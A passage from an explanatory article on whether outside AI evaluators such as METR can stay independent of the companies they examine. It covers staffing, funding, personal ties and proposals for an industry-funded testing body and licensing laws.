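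Outside evaluators may run short of staff before they run short of money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so the six at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its staff. Teams of that size at five companies would take 30 people. METR's funding commitments have grown quickly from total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, but it has to hire from the same small group of specialists as the companies it examines.

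### Whether a guest can be independent

Embedded evaluators gain access but depend more on the company that hosts them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

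More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to limit such pressure. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no AI companies among their owners, and no other significant business with those companies. They also rule out any payment that depends on the findings. A flat fee would meet this last condition, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have some reason to be lenient.

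METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no funding from frontier laboratories, and it says OpenAI didn't pay for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Critics have focused instead on personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

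AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier laboratory are well placed to judge its models. That is a good reason to hire them, but a weaker one for having them examine their friends' work, which an evaluator could partly avoid by choosing which staff assess which laboratory. The disclosures at least let readers judge the ties for themselves.

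Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Even if METR paid for every token it used, it could still lose its desks at Anthropic. Its right to publish gives it some protection, because Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers, and both reportedly sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish before Anthropic became more flexible.

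Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed separating the funding of tests from decisions about them. MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026) describes his plan, in which the industry would fund a testing body with a mostly independent board and government oversight. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is slightly longer than the EU Code's 20 business days, but the plan sets no minimum, so a company could submit a model only three days before release.

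Such a body would be easy to fund. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $9 million, nearly as much as the figure ChinaTalk gives for CAISI. Making companies cooperate would take a law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would have the government license independent organisations to check whether companies meet safety criteria. California has already enacted a framework for such organisations and a register of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the federal bill, warns that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing wouldn't remove that danger if companies could hire the most lenient licensed evaluator.
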